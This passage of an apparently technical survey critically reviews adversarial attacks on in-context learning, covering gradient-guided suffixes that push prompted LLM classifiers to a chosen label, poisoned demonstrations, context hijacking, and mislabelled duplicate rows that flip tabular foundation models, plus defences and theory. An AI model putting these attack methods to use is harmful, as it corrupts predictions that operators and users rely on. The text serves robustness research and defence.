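For sentiment, the researchers fitted the suffixes to only two training reviews and tested them on 1,000 others. For news topics, they used four training articles. In this respect, GGI is closer to Wang and colleagues' shared set of demonstrations than to the basic version of advICL.

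The attacker in this threat model publishes the model and supplies the demonstrations, which users can't see. Such a publisher would have the weights, but could also retrain the model, swap the labels or write a dishonest instruction, so the attack gives them little new power. The attack seems more serious if an outsider downloads an open model, works out the suffixes and contributes altered demonstrations to a public prompt collection. However, the operator who copies those demonstrations can read them, and would see an unrelated word at the end of every example.

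### Results on sentiment and news topics

On SST-2, GGI pushed every classifier towards "positive", so the damage shows up in the accuracy on negative reviews. With eight demonstrations it was as follows:

| Model | No attack | Square | Greedy | TextAttack | GGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B (2022) | 76.4% | 71.6% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPT-6.7B (2022) | 93.0% | 29.0% | 2.0% | 89.4% | 0.2% |
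| LLaMA-7B (2023) | 92.4% | 56.4% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA-13B (2023) | 90.0% | 85.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 81.0% | 68.4% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 0.0% |

Square, Greedy and TextAttack are other search methods that Qiang and colleagues ran for comparison. Under GGI, all five models misclassified almost every negative review. The four older models also classified 100% of positive reviews correctly, because they labelled practically every review positive. On a balanced test set, this gives 50% accuracy, not far below the 55.3% that LLaMA-7B scored with Wang and colleagues' shared set. GGI adds control over which label the model gives.

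GGI did much less damage to Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt had fewer demonstrations. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 86.0% to 73.4% with two demonstrations and from 91.6% to 8.2% with four. Qiang and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make the attack easier. But GGI adds a separate suffix to each demonstration, so a longer prompt also means a larger attack, as with advICL.

The news results don't fit that conclusion. Here the attack tried to make the models label every AG News article "tech":

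| Model and demonstrations | World | Sports | Business | Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 4 | 48.5 → 0.0 | 87.0 → 2.0 | 64.9 → 0.4 | 71.9 → 100 |
| GPT2-XL, 8 | 48.2 → 0.0 | 50.6 → 0.0 | 71.0 → 0.0 | 83.6 → 100 |
| LLaMA-7B, 4 | 68.2 → 0.0 | 96.8 → 20.0 | 66.6 → 0.0 | 49.0 → 98.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, 8 | 88.6 → 29.6 | 97.4 → 56.0 | 78.2 → 0.0 | 61.0 → 100 |

Accuracy on the other topics fell to nearly zero for GPT2-XL in both settings. LLaMA-7B with eight demonstrations still recognised more than half of the sports articles, contrary to the paper's claim that accuracy fell to nearly zero for both models in both settings. The attack on LLaMA-7B was less effective with eight demonstrations than with four, despite the extra attacker tokens. Perhaps eight examples established the four topics more firmly, or the search had more positions to fill and hadn't finished.

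Qiang and colleagues also conclude that larger models are harder to attack. Consistent with this, when GGI attacked prompts with two SST-2 demonstrations, LLaMA-7B classified 0.4% of negative reviews correctly and LLaMA-13B classified 37.8% correctly. With eight demonstrations, both scored 0%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.4% with two demonstrations, far above the larger LLaMA-13B, so differences in training may matter more than size.

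The added tokens also worked with demonstrations other than those they were fitted to. Suffixes learned on the RT film reviews worked on SST-2, but the sentences in SST-2 come from the same collection of reviews as RT, so this result doesn't show that the suffixes would work on product reviews or another task.

To explain the attack, the researchers show a map of LLaMA-7B's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In their example, the added tokens receive the largest weights when the model produces its answer. This fits their view that the suffixes distract the model from the review, but it is a single example, and a token can receive a large weight without causing the answer. Blocking attention to those tokens would be a better test.

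### Whether the gradients made the difference

GGI's advantage on Llama 3.1 8B looks like strong evidence that gradients help, since none of the three rival searches uses them. The Square attack, which other researchers devised for images, picks some of the added tokens, samples replacements and keeps those that give the lowest loss. Greedy searches the vocabulary for the token that lowers the loss most. TextAttack, which Qiang and colleagues set up much as Wang and colleagues did for advICL, replaces characters in the demonstrations with their neighbours on a keyboard.

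But gradients aren't the only difference between the searches. Qiang and colleagues don't report how many iterations or model runs each method was allowed. An attack that stops after 500 runs could easily do worse than one that stops after 50,000, whether or not it uses gradients.

TextAttack also has a different goal from GGI, as it tries to change the model's answers, while GGI tries to make the model give one particular label. On AG News with eight demonstrations, TextAttack reduced LLaMA-7B's accuracy on "tech" articles from 61.0% to 24.8%, whereas GGI was meant to raise it. TextAttack also misspells existing words and can't add new ones. Because of these differences, its failure against Llama 3.1 8B is weak evidence about whether gradients help an attack.

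Greedy is the fairest comparison, because it adds the same kind of token and pursues the same target. With two SST-2 demonstrations, accuracy on negative reviews was:

| Model | No attack | Greedy | GGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 38.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPT-6.7B | 87.8% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA-7B | 86.3% | 47.6% | 0.4% |
| LLaMA-13B | 76.4% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 53.0% | 73.4% |

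Greedy therefore did 20 points more damage than GGI to the newest model when the prompt was short, but it did none with eight demonstrations. The results for the older models are mixed too. The two OPT and two LLaMA models give 24 comparisons across both review datasets and prompts with two, four and eight demonstrations. GGI left fewer negative reviews correctly classified in 13 comparisons, and Greedy did so in three, all on LLaMA-13B. The other eight were ties, usually because neither method left any negative reviews correctly classified.

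At any single step, a greedy search that tries every token in the vocabulary must find the best replacement for that position, which a gradient can only estimate. Qiang and colleagues describe their own method, GGI, as an efficient approximation to this search. GGI could still do better over many steps, since its random choices may help it escape a local optimum. But Greedy left Llama 3.1 8B slightly more accurate on negative reviews than it was before the attack. The likelier explanations for this result are that Greedy tried only a small part of the vocabulary, stopped early, or found tokens that worked only on the two training reviews.

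The researchers also plot the loss over iterations for GPT2-XL. GGI's loss falls steadily, while the losses of Square and Greedy go up and down. A search that keeps only improvements shouldn't produce a rising loss on the same inputs, so either Square and Greedy must have worked differently from their descriptions, or the inputs changed between iterations. The plot also doesn't show which method uses the least computation, because an iteration may take many more model runs in one method than in another.

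These results suggest that gradients make it practical to search a large vocabulary. On several models, GGI found strong suffixes where the other searches didn't. To measure how much of this is due to the gradient, researchers could allow every method the same number of model runs, counting each backward pass toward the limit, and compare GGI with a version that replaces its ranked candidates with random ones but is otherwise unchanged.

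The paper's first version included an even simpler comparison, which added random tokens without any search. On LLaMA-7B with eight RT demonstrations, this lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 97.8% to 7.5%. Much of the damage to that model therefore didn't require a search. With two demonstrations, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 1.8% on negative reviews and from 86.0% to 36.3% on positive ones. As with ICLPoison, accuracy this far below chance suggests that the model often answered with a word that was neither label. GGI's own results don't have this problem, because a model that scores 100% on positive reviews is clearly still producing the label.

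### Adding clean demonstrations

Qiang and colleagues propose countering the attack with extra, unaltered demonstrations, placed either before or after the altered ones. They compare this with Onion, a filter that removes words that make a text less predictable to a language model. They measure the share of lost accuracy that a defence restores:

recovered share = (accuracy with defence − accuracy under attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack)

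The figures below are for negative reviews and prompts with four altered demonstrations. The recovered share is in brackets.

| Model and dataset | No attack | GGI | Clean ones first | Clean ones last | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, SST-2 | 93.8 | 2.0 | 56.0 (58.8%) | 33.8 (34.6%) | 17.6 (17.0%) |
| OPT-6.7B, RT | 93.1 | 0.0 | 60.6 (65.1%) | 18.6 (20.0%) | 34.1 (36.6%) |
| Vicuna-7B, SST-2 | 81.4 | 19.0 | 69.6 (81.1%) | 17.8 (0%) | 67.4 (77.6%) |
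| Vicuna-7B, RT | 80.5 | 6.7 | 70.4 (86.3%) | 6.2 (0%) | 60.6 (73.0%) |
| LLaMA-13B, SST-2 | 88.0 | 13.4 | 68.4 (73.7%) | 13.2 (0%) | 23.6 (13.7%) |
| LLaMA-13B, RT | 92.1 | 2.4 | 74.7 (80.6%) | 18.8 (18.3%) | 5.4 (3.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SST-2 | 91.6 | 8.2 | 41.8 (40.3%) | 43.8 (42.7%) | 8.0 (0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RT | 95.7 | 33.8 | 74.5 (65.8%) | 72.8 (63.0%) | 27.0 (0%) |

Clean demonstrations at the start of the prompt helped every model, often greatly, but did not fully undo the attack. On SST-2, Llama 3.1 8B still misclassified more than half of the negative reviews.

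The researchers say that putting clean examples first works better because the model attends mainly to the front of the list of demonstrations. Their attention maps for the defence fit this explanation, as do the results for OPT, Vicuna and LLaMA-13B. But on Llama 3.1 8B, clean examples worked about equally well whether or not they came first, so the explanation doesn't seem to hold for the newest model.

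Placing the clean examples first also requires control over the start of the prompt. In the paper's threat model, the publisher hides the demonstrations from users, who could presumably add clean examples only after them. The defence is much weaker in that order for three of the four models. An operator who can see and edit the whole prompt could put the clean examples first, but could also delete the suspicious words or replace the altered examples.

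Onion's results complicate Qiang and colleagues' claim that the attack is hard to detect. The claim is based on perplexity, which rose only slightly in 100 prompts attacked with GGI and much more in prompts with misspellings. Perplexity is averaged over a long prompt, so one or two odd tokens per demonstration have little effect on it. Onion tests words one at a time, so it can still find these tokens, and it restored most of the lost accuracy on Vicuna. But it did not improve accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, so an operator couldn't rely on it.

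Qiang and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects the defence. Such an attacker could include clean demonstrations in the prompt while fitting the suffixes, to search for tokens that work alongside them. If the operator draws the clean demonstrations at random, the attacker could fit the suffixes to several draws at once. The recovered shares therefore apply only to attacks designed for an undefended prompt.

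Experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues give a reason to expect a stronger attacker to do better. They trained their character-level classifier on articles altered by a fast version of their attack, which applied all its changes after a single gradient calculation. This training lowered the success rate of the slower, step-by-step search from 98.16% to 69.32%, so it helped but didn't stop an attack stronger than the one used in training.

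*ICLShield* (2025), a defence against backdoors (trigger-based attacks such as ICLAttack), chooses the added examples more carefully. It treats the prompt as evidence for two competing ideas, the real task and the attacker's rule, and adds clean examples to strengthen the first. It selects examples for which the model is confident of the correct answer, or which resemble the poisoned ones. The paper calls this the first defence against backdoors in in-context learning, although Qiang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mo and colleagues that already used clean demonstrations against backdoors. A similar selection might improve the defence against GGI, but GGI has no trigger and acts on every input, so results on backdoors don't show whether it would.

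### Newer attacks and attacks on the test input

The newest model in Qiang and colleagues' experiments dates from 2024, and the largest has 13 billion weights. GGI gives every demonstration a suffix of the same length. *BAM-ICL*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, extends the attack by first using gradients on similar data to learn how much to alter each demonstration. It then applies the attack to demonstrations that arrive one at a time, when the attacker can change only the current one. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier attacks and good transfer to other models. If the attack does transfer well, an attacker could prepare demonstrations on an open model and use them against one whose weights are secret.

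Published gradient attacks on the test input of a classifier prompted with demonstrations are hard to find, and there may be none. The closest recent work is on related tasks. *GradingAttack* (2026), for example, attacks language models that mark students' answers. It can use GCG, the 2023 method by Zou and colleagues on which GGI builds, to add a string of tokens to the grader's prompt and obtain a chosen grade. A grade is much like a label, so the same search should be possible against a prompted classifier. But the added tokens don't have to read like part of the answer, so this is easier than altering a review while keeping it natural.

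*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) uses gradients to replace tokens in questions that require reasoning, and also inserts random tokens. A separate attack shifts the question's embeddings slightly without choosing real tokens, so someone who can submit only text couldn't carry it out.

It is still unclear whether gradient-guided attacks would find many more errors than TextFooler or BERT-Attack when the altered test input has to keep its meaning. *HotFlip*'s 2% success rate on film reviews doesn't settle this, because the attack replaced at most two words per review and targeted a small network. A direct test would attack the same prompted model with the same list of permitted synonyms, once using gradients and once using only the model's output scores.

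## Gradient attacks on small transformers and tabular models

GGI could use gradients only to shortlist tokens. If the demonstrations are lists of numbers instead of text, an attacker can follow the gradient directly, and against the simplest models can calculate the exact change needed with a formula. Researchers have used such attacks to test in-context learning without the complications of editing text, on small transformers trained to do linear regression and on larger ones that classify rows of a table.

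### One changed label in a linear model

In the regression tasks, each demonstration consists of a list of features x and a numerical label y = w · x. The hidden weights w differ from task to task, and the model has to predict the label of a new input x_q from the demonstrations alone. The simplest transformer that can do this has a single attention layer without softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into weights that sum to 1. Once trained, it predicts

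ŷ = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ (xᵢᵀ W x_q)

where N is the number of demonstrations and W is a matrix fixed during training. The product xᵢᵀ W x_q measures how similar demonstration i is to the test input, so the prediction is an average of the labels weighted by similarity. One step of gradient descent gives the same answer: start a linear model with all its weights at zero, take one step that reduces its squared error on the demonstrations, and let W set the size and direction of the step.

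If an attacker changes the label of demonstration j by δ, every other term stays the same and the prediction moves by δ (x_jᵀ W x_q) / N. To move it by exactly Δ, the attacker therefore chooses

δ = N · Δ / (x_jᵀ W x_q)

With 20 demonstrations, a product of 2 and a desired shift of 3, the label has to change by 20 × 3 / 2 = 30. The formula works for any target if the product isn't zero.

The attacker could instead keep the label and change the features. The shortest change that works points in the direction of W x_q and has length N · Δ / (|y_j| · ‖W x_q‖). If the label is 4 and W x_q has length 4, the change has length 60 / 16 = 3.75. With 20 features drawn from a standard normal distribution, as in the experiments below, labels and feature lists both have a typical size of about 4.5, so a label shifted by 30 would stand out, while a feature change of 3.75 is shorter than a typical feature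 list.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) prove that replacing any single demonstration can force this kind of model to make any prediction. The proof assumes an idealised training process with unlimited tasks and infinitely small steps, and it holds at every stage of training. The replacement can have ordinary features and an extreme label, or an ordinary label and unusual features. The attacker needs W, the test input and all the other demonstrations to compute it. The model is vulnerable because it averages everything it receives and can't discard an outlier. Ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear model, has the same weakness.

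### Number and share of altered demonstrations

The theorem puts no limit on the size of the alteration. Suppose instead that the attacker can change each label by at most B and can alter k of the N demonstrations. If the products have an average size of c, the largest possible shift is about

(k / N) · B · c

For B = 10 and c = 2, this gives:

| Demonstrations | One altered | 5% altered | All altered |
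|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 20 |

Extra clean demonstrations dilute the effect of a single bad one, but more demonstrations don't help if the attacker can alter the same share of them. Wang and colleagues let advICL edit every demonstration, so their longer prompts lacked this protection. But the formula doesn't explain why advICL's success rate rose with length, since the last column stays constant.

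Anwar and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. They trained separate eight-layer models for different prompt lengths. Longer prompts made the models more robust when the number of altered demonstrations was held constant, but made almost no difference when the proportion of altered demonstrations was held constant. They set no explicit limit on the size of the changes, but ran each attack for a fixed number of gradient steps, which in practice limits how far it can move the numbers.

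### Attacks on trained GPT-2-style models

The eight-layer models have 6.4 million weights, and Anwar and colleagues trained them only on linear regression, with 20 features and 40 demonstrations per task. The attack picks some demonstrations at random, starts the values it can change at zero, and adjusts them with 100 steps of gradient descent to move the prediction towards a chosen wrong answer. That answer is the label that a different weight vector, at right angles to the task's real one, would give. According to the paper, this vector has length 20, more than four times the typical length of a real one, so many targets may lie far outside the range of ordinary labels.

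The researchers measured two errors, each averaged over 1,000 prompts for each of three training runs. Targeted error is the squared distance between the prediction and the attacker's answer, so a low value means the attack succeeded. Ground-truth error is the squared distance between the prediction and the correct answer. The paper gives these errors in graphs.

Altering the features of a single demonstration brought the targeted error close to zero. Attacks on labels usually had to alter several demonstrations to get a low error, although a single label is always enough in the one-layer model. Altering features and labels together worked slightly better than altering features alone. Models with more layers, up to 16, were not consistently more robust.

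### Adversarial training and the strength of the test

Anwar and colleagues then trained models on attacked prompts in two ways. Adversarial pretraining used attacked prompts for all 500,000 training steps, while adversarial fine-tuning used them for 100,000 extra steps after ordinary training. To save time, they built each training attack with five gradient steps instead of 100.

Adversarial pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning both made the models much harder to hijack, and fine-tuning did about as well as pretraining with a fifth of the adversarial steps. The protection extended to larger attacks than those used in training. For example, models trained against altered features in three demonstrations also resisted attacks on seven. Training against feature attacks gave only modest protection against label attacks, and vice versa. Accuracy on clean prompts fell moderately after training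 against label attacks and very little after training against feature attacks.

A one-layer linear model could not have learned this resistance, because the attack formula works for any nonzero W. If the robustness is real, the deeper models must have learned to do something other than average the demonstrations, such as giving less weight to those that don't fit the rest. But there may still be harmful alterations that 100 steps of gradient descent no longer find.

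The paper's own test on least squares is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Least squares predicts Σ hᵢ yᵢ, where the weights hᵢ depend only on the features, so changing one label by Δ / h_j shifts the prediction by Δ and can hit any target exactly. But when the researchers attacked a single label by gradient descent, with 1,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.01, the attack did much worse than one on features. With 40 demonstrations and 20 features, h_j has a typical size of about 0.16. Each step then closes a fraction 2 × 0.01 × 0.16² ≈ 0.0005 of the gap, and about 60% of it remains after 1,000 steps. The label attack did poorly because the search was too slow, not because least squares is robust to label changes.

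The results for label attacks on transformers could partly reflect the same problem, since the number of steps was fixed there too. The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best within 100 steps and found that momentum, a common way to speed up gradient descent, didn't help. They did not report trying a different kind of search, which would better test whether adversarial training had removed the harmful alterations.

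### Gradient attacks on rows of a table

TabPFN and TabICL are transformers that classify rows of a table. Their developers pretrain them mostly on artificial tables. A user supplies labelled rows as the context, which serve as the demonstrations, and the model classifies new rows without further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked the new row without changing the context. Their attacker had white-box access and knew the context, which held up to 10,000 rows.

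The tests used three datasets: credit applications (LCLD, 28 features), web addresses that may be phishing (URL, 63 features) and intensive-care patients (WIDS, 186 features). The first attack, CAPGD, takes ten steps that push every feature in the direction that raises the loss. A penalty and a repair step keep the row plausible, so that a salary can't become negative, for example. The second attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then a genetic search, which needs only the model's probabilities. The total change to a row could not exceed a distance of 0.5.

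The figures are the share of positive rows, such as phishing addresses, that each model still classified correctly. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and STG, a neural network, are conventional models trained on each dataset. CAPGD can't attack XGBoost because decision trees have no useful gradient.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
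| LCLD | TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| LCLD | XGBoost | 67.9% | – | 10.3% |
| LCLD | STG | 66.0% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| URL | TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| URL | TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| URL | XGBoost | 97.4% | – | 16.3% |
| URL | STG | 93.3% | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| WIDS | TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| WIDS | TabICL | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |
| WIDS | XGBoost | 80.4% | – | 35.7% |
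| WIDS | STG | 77.6% | 64.2% | 63.6% |

The in-context models were far less robust than STG but about as robust as XGBoost, so the weakness isn't specific to in-context learning. Testing with the gradient attack alone also gives a poor estimate of the worst case. On URL, TabICL kept 82.9% accuracy under CAPGD, but adding the genetic search cut this to 20.2%. Giving CAPGD more steps changed little, whereas increasing the genetic search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the accuracy of both models on URL. An attacker who sees only the model's scores can run the genetic search, but Djilani and colleagues did not report its results without CAPGD, so we can't tell how much the gradients added.

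They tested two defences. One fine-tunes the weights on attacked rows. The other leaves the weights alone and gradually replaces the rows in the context with attacked versions that keep their correct labels, much as DARD does with retrieved demonstrations. The figures below are for accuracy under CAA, with defences also built using CAA:

| Dataset and model | No defence | Fine-tuned weights | Attacked rows in context |
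|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabPFNv2 | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% |
| LCLD, TabICL | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
| URL, TabPFNv2 | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| URL, TabICL | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% |
| WIDS, TabPFNv2 | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% |
| WIDS, TabICL | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% |

Changing the context worked much better and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary rows. Conventional models can do better still with adversarial training. For example, TabTransformer kept 69.9% accuracy on LCLD under CAA.

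The defence was much weaker when the researchers built it with CAPGD alone. TabPFNv2 on URL then scored 94.7% against CAPGD but only 25.9% against CAA, almost the same as with no defence. Testing with gradients alone would therefore have made the classifier look safe.

Unlike Qiang and colleagues' revised study of GGI, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared its attacks with random changes of the same maximum size. Nassiri and colleagues attacked TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network traffic datasets, in which the models had to recognise network attacks. They trained a small neural network to imitate the target model's probabilities, then followed that network's gradients instead of the target's own.

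On the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, the optimised attack on TabICL succeeded 35.1 percentage points more often than random noise when each feature could change by up to 0.05 standard deviations. At 0.5 standard deviations, the difference was 0.6 points, so a high success rate may show only that a model is sensitive to any change of that size. On N-BaIoT, the difference instead grew from 0.1 to 51.4 points over the same range. The attack could alter every feature freely, so some altered rows may describe traffic that no network could produce.

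### One mislabelled copy in the context

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) found that one bad row among thousands can matter, contrary to what the linear formula suggests. The attack used no gradients. It made an exact copy of the row that the model was about to classify, gave the copy the wrong label, and put it in the context in place of a random row. The test covered 30 two-class datasets, with contexts of at most 2,400 rows.

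One mislabeled copy reversed 53% of TabICLv2's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN-3.5's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. Correctly labeled copies reversed only one prediction in the entire experiment, so the wrong label caused the errors. Performance on other rows hardly changed, so an operator who monitors only overall accuracy would miss the attack.

Even the linear model is more vulnerable to a copy of the query than to an ordinary row. If W leaves vectors unchanged in the earlier example, x_q has length 4. The product for an exact copy is then 16 instead of 2, so shifting the prediction by 3 takes a label change of 3.75 instead of 30. But the copy's influence still shrinks in proportion to N. Softmax attention removes that protection because its weights depend on how well each row matches the query and can concentrate on a few rows. In TabPFN-3.5, the probability of the wrong class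 is the total attention weight on rows with that label. For the predictions that one copy reversed, the copy received 31% of the weight on average. It also raised the share on genuine rows of the wrong class from 11% to 45%. The altered-share argument therefore applies to shares of attention, which can be very different from shares of rows.

This explains why these models can tolerate many errors in the context and still fail because of a single targeted one. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, a 2026 study of TabPFN, reports that accuracy stayed high in synthetic tests as the proportion of mislabelled rows grew. Nassiri and colleagues relabelled malicious traffic as harmless without targeting any particular test row. With a fifth of the context poisoned this way, TabPFN-2.5 still scored 98.9% on CIC-IDS2017 and TabICL scored 88.2%. When they instead gave ten of the 2,000 context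 rows an artificial marker and a "harmless" label, TabPFN-2.5 classified malicious rows with the same marker as harmless 95.9% of the time, and TabICL did so 99.7% of the time. Filling up to 20% of the context with genuine, correctly labelled rows close to the other class had no clear effect.

Conventional models can also follow a mislabelled copy if it gets into their training data. In Alparslan's tests, one copy reversed 98.7% of correct predictions by a random forest, 52% by CatBoost (another tree-based method) and 1.8% by logistic regression. With in-context models, the timing is different because a row in a live database can affect the next prediction and then disappear. Alparslan argues that these models reason soundly from forged evidence, which also fits the label-swap attacks on LLaMA-2. Checking the context for exact duplicates of the row to be classified caught every copy and wrongly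 flagged about 2% of ordinary rows. A near-copy would get past this check, and so might a row built with gradients to resemble the target only in the model's internal representations. Alparslan did not test either.

### Failed transfer and the claim of different algorithms

Earlier studies had concluded that GPT-2-style transformers solve linear regression in context by least squares, or by something like gradient descent. Anwar and colleagues reasoned that two models running the same algorithm should be vulnerable to the same attacks. They altered the features of three demonstrations to hijack one transformer, then gave the same prompt to others. The attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers, even if the models started from different random weights. Transfer between models with identical designs got steadily worse as the models got larger. The researchers suggest that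 these larger models may have learned different algorithms.

Similarly, the exact formula for the one-layer model hijacked trained one-layer models almost perfectly, but GPT-2-style models made large errors on the same prompts without giving the attacker's answer. Attacks also transferred poorly to and from least squares, and feature attacks transferred worse from transformers to least squares than in the other direction.

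A failed targeted attack is weak evidence of a different algorithm, because the target is an exact number. If two one-layer models both perform one step of gradient descent, but the second takes a step 1.5 times as large, an attack that makes the first predict 10 makes the second predict 15. That is a squared error of 25, although the algorithm is the same. Larger transformers could also agree closely on ordinary prompts but differ on the extreme values that attacks produce, which they were not trained to handle. The 16-layer model behaved anomalously throughout the comparison with least squares, and the 12-layer one sometimes did, so the results for the largest models may partly reflect how well training went for those particular models.

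Djilani and colleagues built attacks on TabPFNv2 with one context and tried them on the same model, with identical weights, given another context. On LCLD, attacks built with the target's exact context left 9.2% of positive rows correctly classified. Attacks built with a different sample from the same data left 32.6%, and those built with a tenth of the original context left 46.0%. Anwar and colleagues' experiment differed in that every model received the same prompt, but these results show that transfer can easily weaken even when the model and its algorithm stay the same.

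Intervening inside a model gives more direct evidence. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a weighted vote of the context rows' labels, with the weights set by attention in a late layer. When they made those weights equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, which is what always choosing the most common class would achieve. TabICLv2 behaves as if it averages the rows of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. Both models were about 86% accurate on 49 datasets. Applying TabICLv2's rule to TabPFNv2's internal representations lowered accuracy by 33 points, and the reverse swap lowered it by 40. Biloš and colleagues present their rules as descriptions that reproduce the models' behaviour, not as accounts of every internal step. They also compared models with different architectures, whereas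 the claim about random starting points concerns models with the same architecture.

Anwar and colleagues' results show that their transformers do not always match least squares or one-step gradient descent. They don't establish which algorithm any of the transformers uses on ordinary prompts, or whether two training runs produced different algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that the differences could come from different parameter settings of a single algorithm.

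### Where language models differ

A text classifier's labels come from a fixed list, so an attacker can't raise one by 30. If the two labels are −1 and +1, the largest possible change is 2. In the one-layer example with 20 demonstrations and a product of 2, that change moves the output by only 0.2, so any prediction with a larger margin keeps its label. The theorem that one label can force any output therefore has no direct equivalent for prompted classifiers. Alparslan's attack is closer to what is possible with text, because it needs only an ordinary wrong label and control over the features. The textual version would be a demonstration that repeats the test input with the wrong label, and in retrieval-based ICL a similarity search would probably select it.

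The success of adversarial training is even harder to extend to language models. Anwar and colleagues could generate unlimited regression tasks, all of one type, and attack each one with gradients during training. A language model has to handle many types of task, and it also knows what words mean. That knowledge may help it reject a false demonstration, or may give an attacker something else to exploit. Each training attack on text would also require a search over tokens, which takes far more computation than five gradient steps.

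Attacks built on one language model can still harm another, even though attacks transferred poorly between the regression models. An attacker who only wants errors doesn't need to make the model predict an exact number. Attacks computed with the formula for the one-layer model missed their targets on GPT-2-style transformers but still made their predictions much worse, and ICLPoison's alterations, built on LLaMA-2-7B, lowered GPT-4's accuracy.

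## What has been proved about depth, size and adversarial training

The theorem that one altered demonstration can force any prediction puts no limit on the size of the alteration. Later theoretical papers restrict the attacker and examine whether deeper, larger or adversarially trained models are then less vulnerable. They study transformers far simpler than language models, mostly with linear attention, that take lists of numbers as inputs.

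The papers also differ in what the attacker may change, and a guarantee against one kind of change doesn't carry over to another. For example, an attacker who can alter one demonstration without limit can still force the output of a one-layer linear model that training has made robust to altered test inputs.

### Depth and misleading demonstrations

In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues study an attack in which every demonstration is correct but misleading. They first show it on GPT-2, which normally completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". After two copies of a sentence saying that Nadal is not good at basketball, the 12-layer version answered "basketball". The 24-layer version did so after eight copies and the 36-layer version after 11.

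Their theorem concerns a task with two labels, where an input's label depends on which side of a flat boundary it lies. The boundary's direction varies between tasks but stays close to a typical one, which the model can memorise. The model is an L-layer linear transformer trained on clean prompts of n demonstrations. The attacker then fills the prompt with N copies of one example, the point on the boundary nearest to the test input, and gives it the opposite label to that input. This label would be correct if the point lay just across the boundary. Qiu and colleagues' reversed film reviews are a rough equivalent in text.

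The proof treats the L layers as L steps of gradient descent on the demonstrations, starting from the memorised direction. The best step size is proportional to 1/(nL), so a deeper model takes more steps but smaller ones. Each step closes a fraction a/L of the gap between the model's initial output for the misleading example and that example's label. The bound is

error ≤ c₁ − c₂ (1 − a/L)ᴸ, where a is roughly Nd/n

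Here d is the number of features, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The term (1 − a/L)ᴸ is the share of the gap left after all L steps, so a higher value means the model has kept more of what it memorised.

Suppose d is 20, n is 4,000, and the constants and logarithms omitted by "roughly" amount to 1. With 100 copies, a is 0.5. The last column shows how many copies the model can receive before less than half of the gap remains.

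| Layers | Share surviving 100 copies | Copies tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 100 |
| 2 | 56.3% | 117 |
| 4 | 58.6% | 127 |
| 8 | 59.7% | 133 |
| Unlimited | 60.7% | 139 |

Depth helps, but the benefit soon levels off, because (1 − a/L)ᴸ approaches e⁻ᵃ. Even unlimited depth raises the number of copies tolerated by only 39%. Training on longer prompts helps more. Doubling n doubles that number, because the model learns to give each demonstration less weight. The rise from two copies to 11 in GPT-2 is much larger than this example would suggest. The deeper versions of GPT-2 are also wider, so depth may not be the only cause.

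The result depends most on the assumption that training produces this optimal form of gradient descent. Li and colleagues prove only that a transformer can carry it out. They also give every layer the same step size, arguing that the order of the steps doesn't matter, but this doesn't show that equal steps are best. The formula gives an upper bound on the error, so a smaller bound for deeper models doesn't prove that they make fewer errors. In the linear transformers they trained, deeper models did keep higher accuracy, as predicted, although accuracy fell towards 50% as the number of copies grew. The attacked prompts contained no ordinary demonstrations, so the theorem doesn't cover a prompt that is only partly contaminated.

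### Training on altered demonstrations

Anwar and colleagues found in experiments that models trained against attacks on three demonstrations also resisted attacks on seven. A proof by Fu and colleagues gives this some theoretical support, showing that training with very few altered demonstrations can make a model strongly robust. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) cites that earlier proof but examines a different mismatch between training and attack, in which training alters the model's internal representation of the demonstrations while the attacker alters the demonstrations themselves.

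The task is linear regression, and the model is a single linear attention layer preceded by an embedding matrix, which converts each list of features into another list. Training minimises

average of max ½ (ŷ − y)², with the maximum over changes of length at most ε to each embedded demonstration

where ŷ is the model's prediction for an unaltered test input and y is the correct answer. At test time, the attacker changes the original features of the last M demonstrations.

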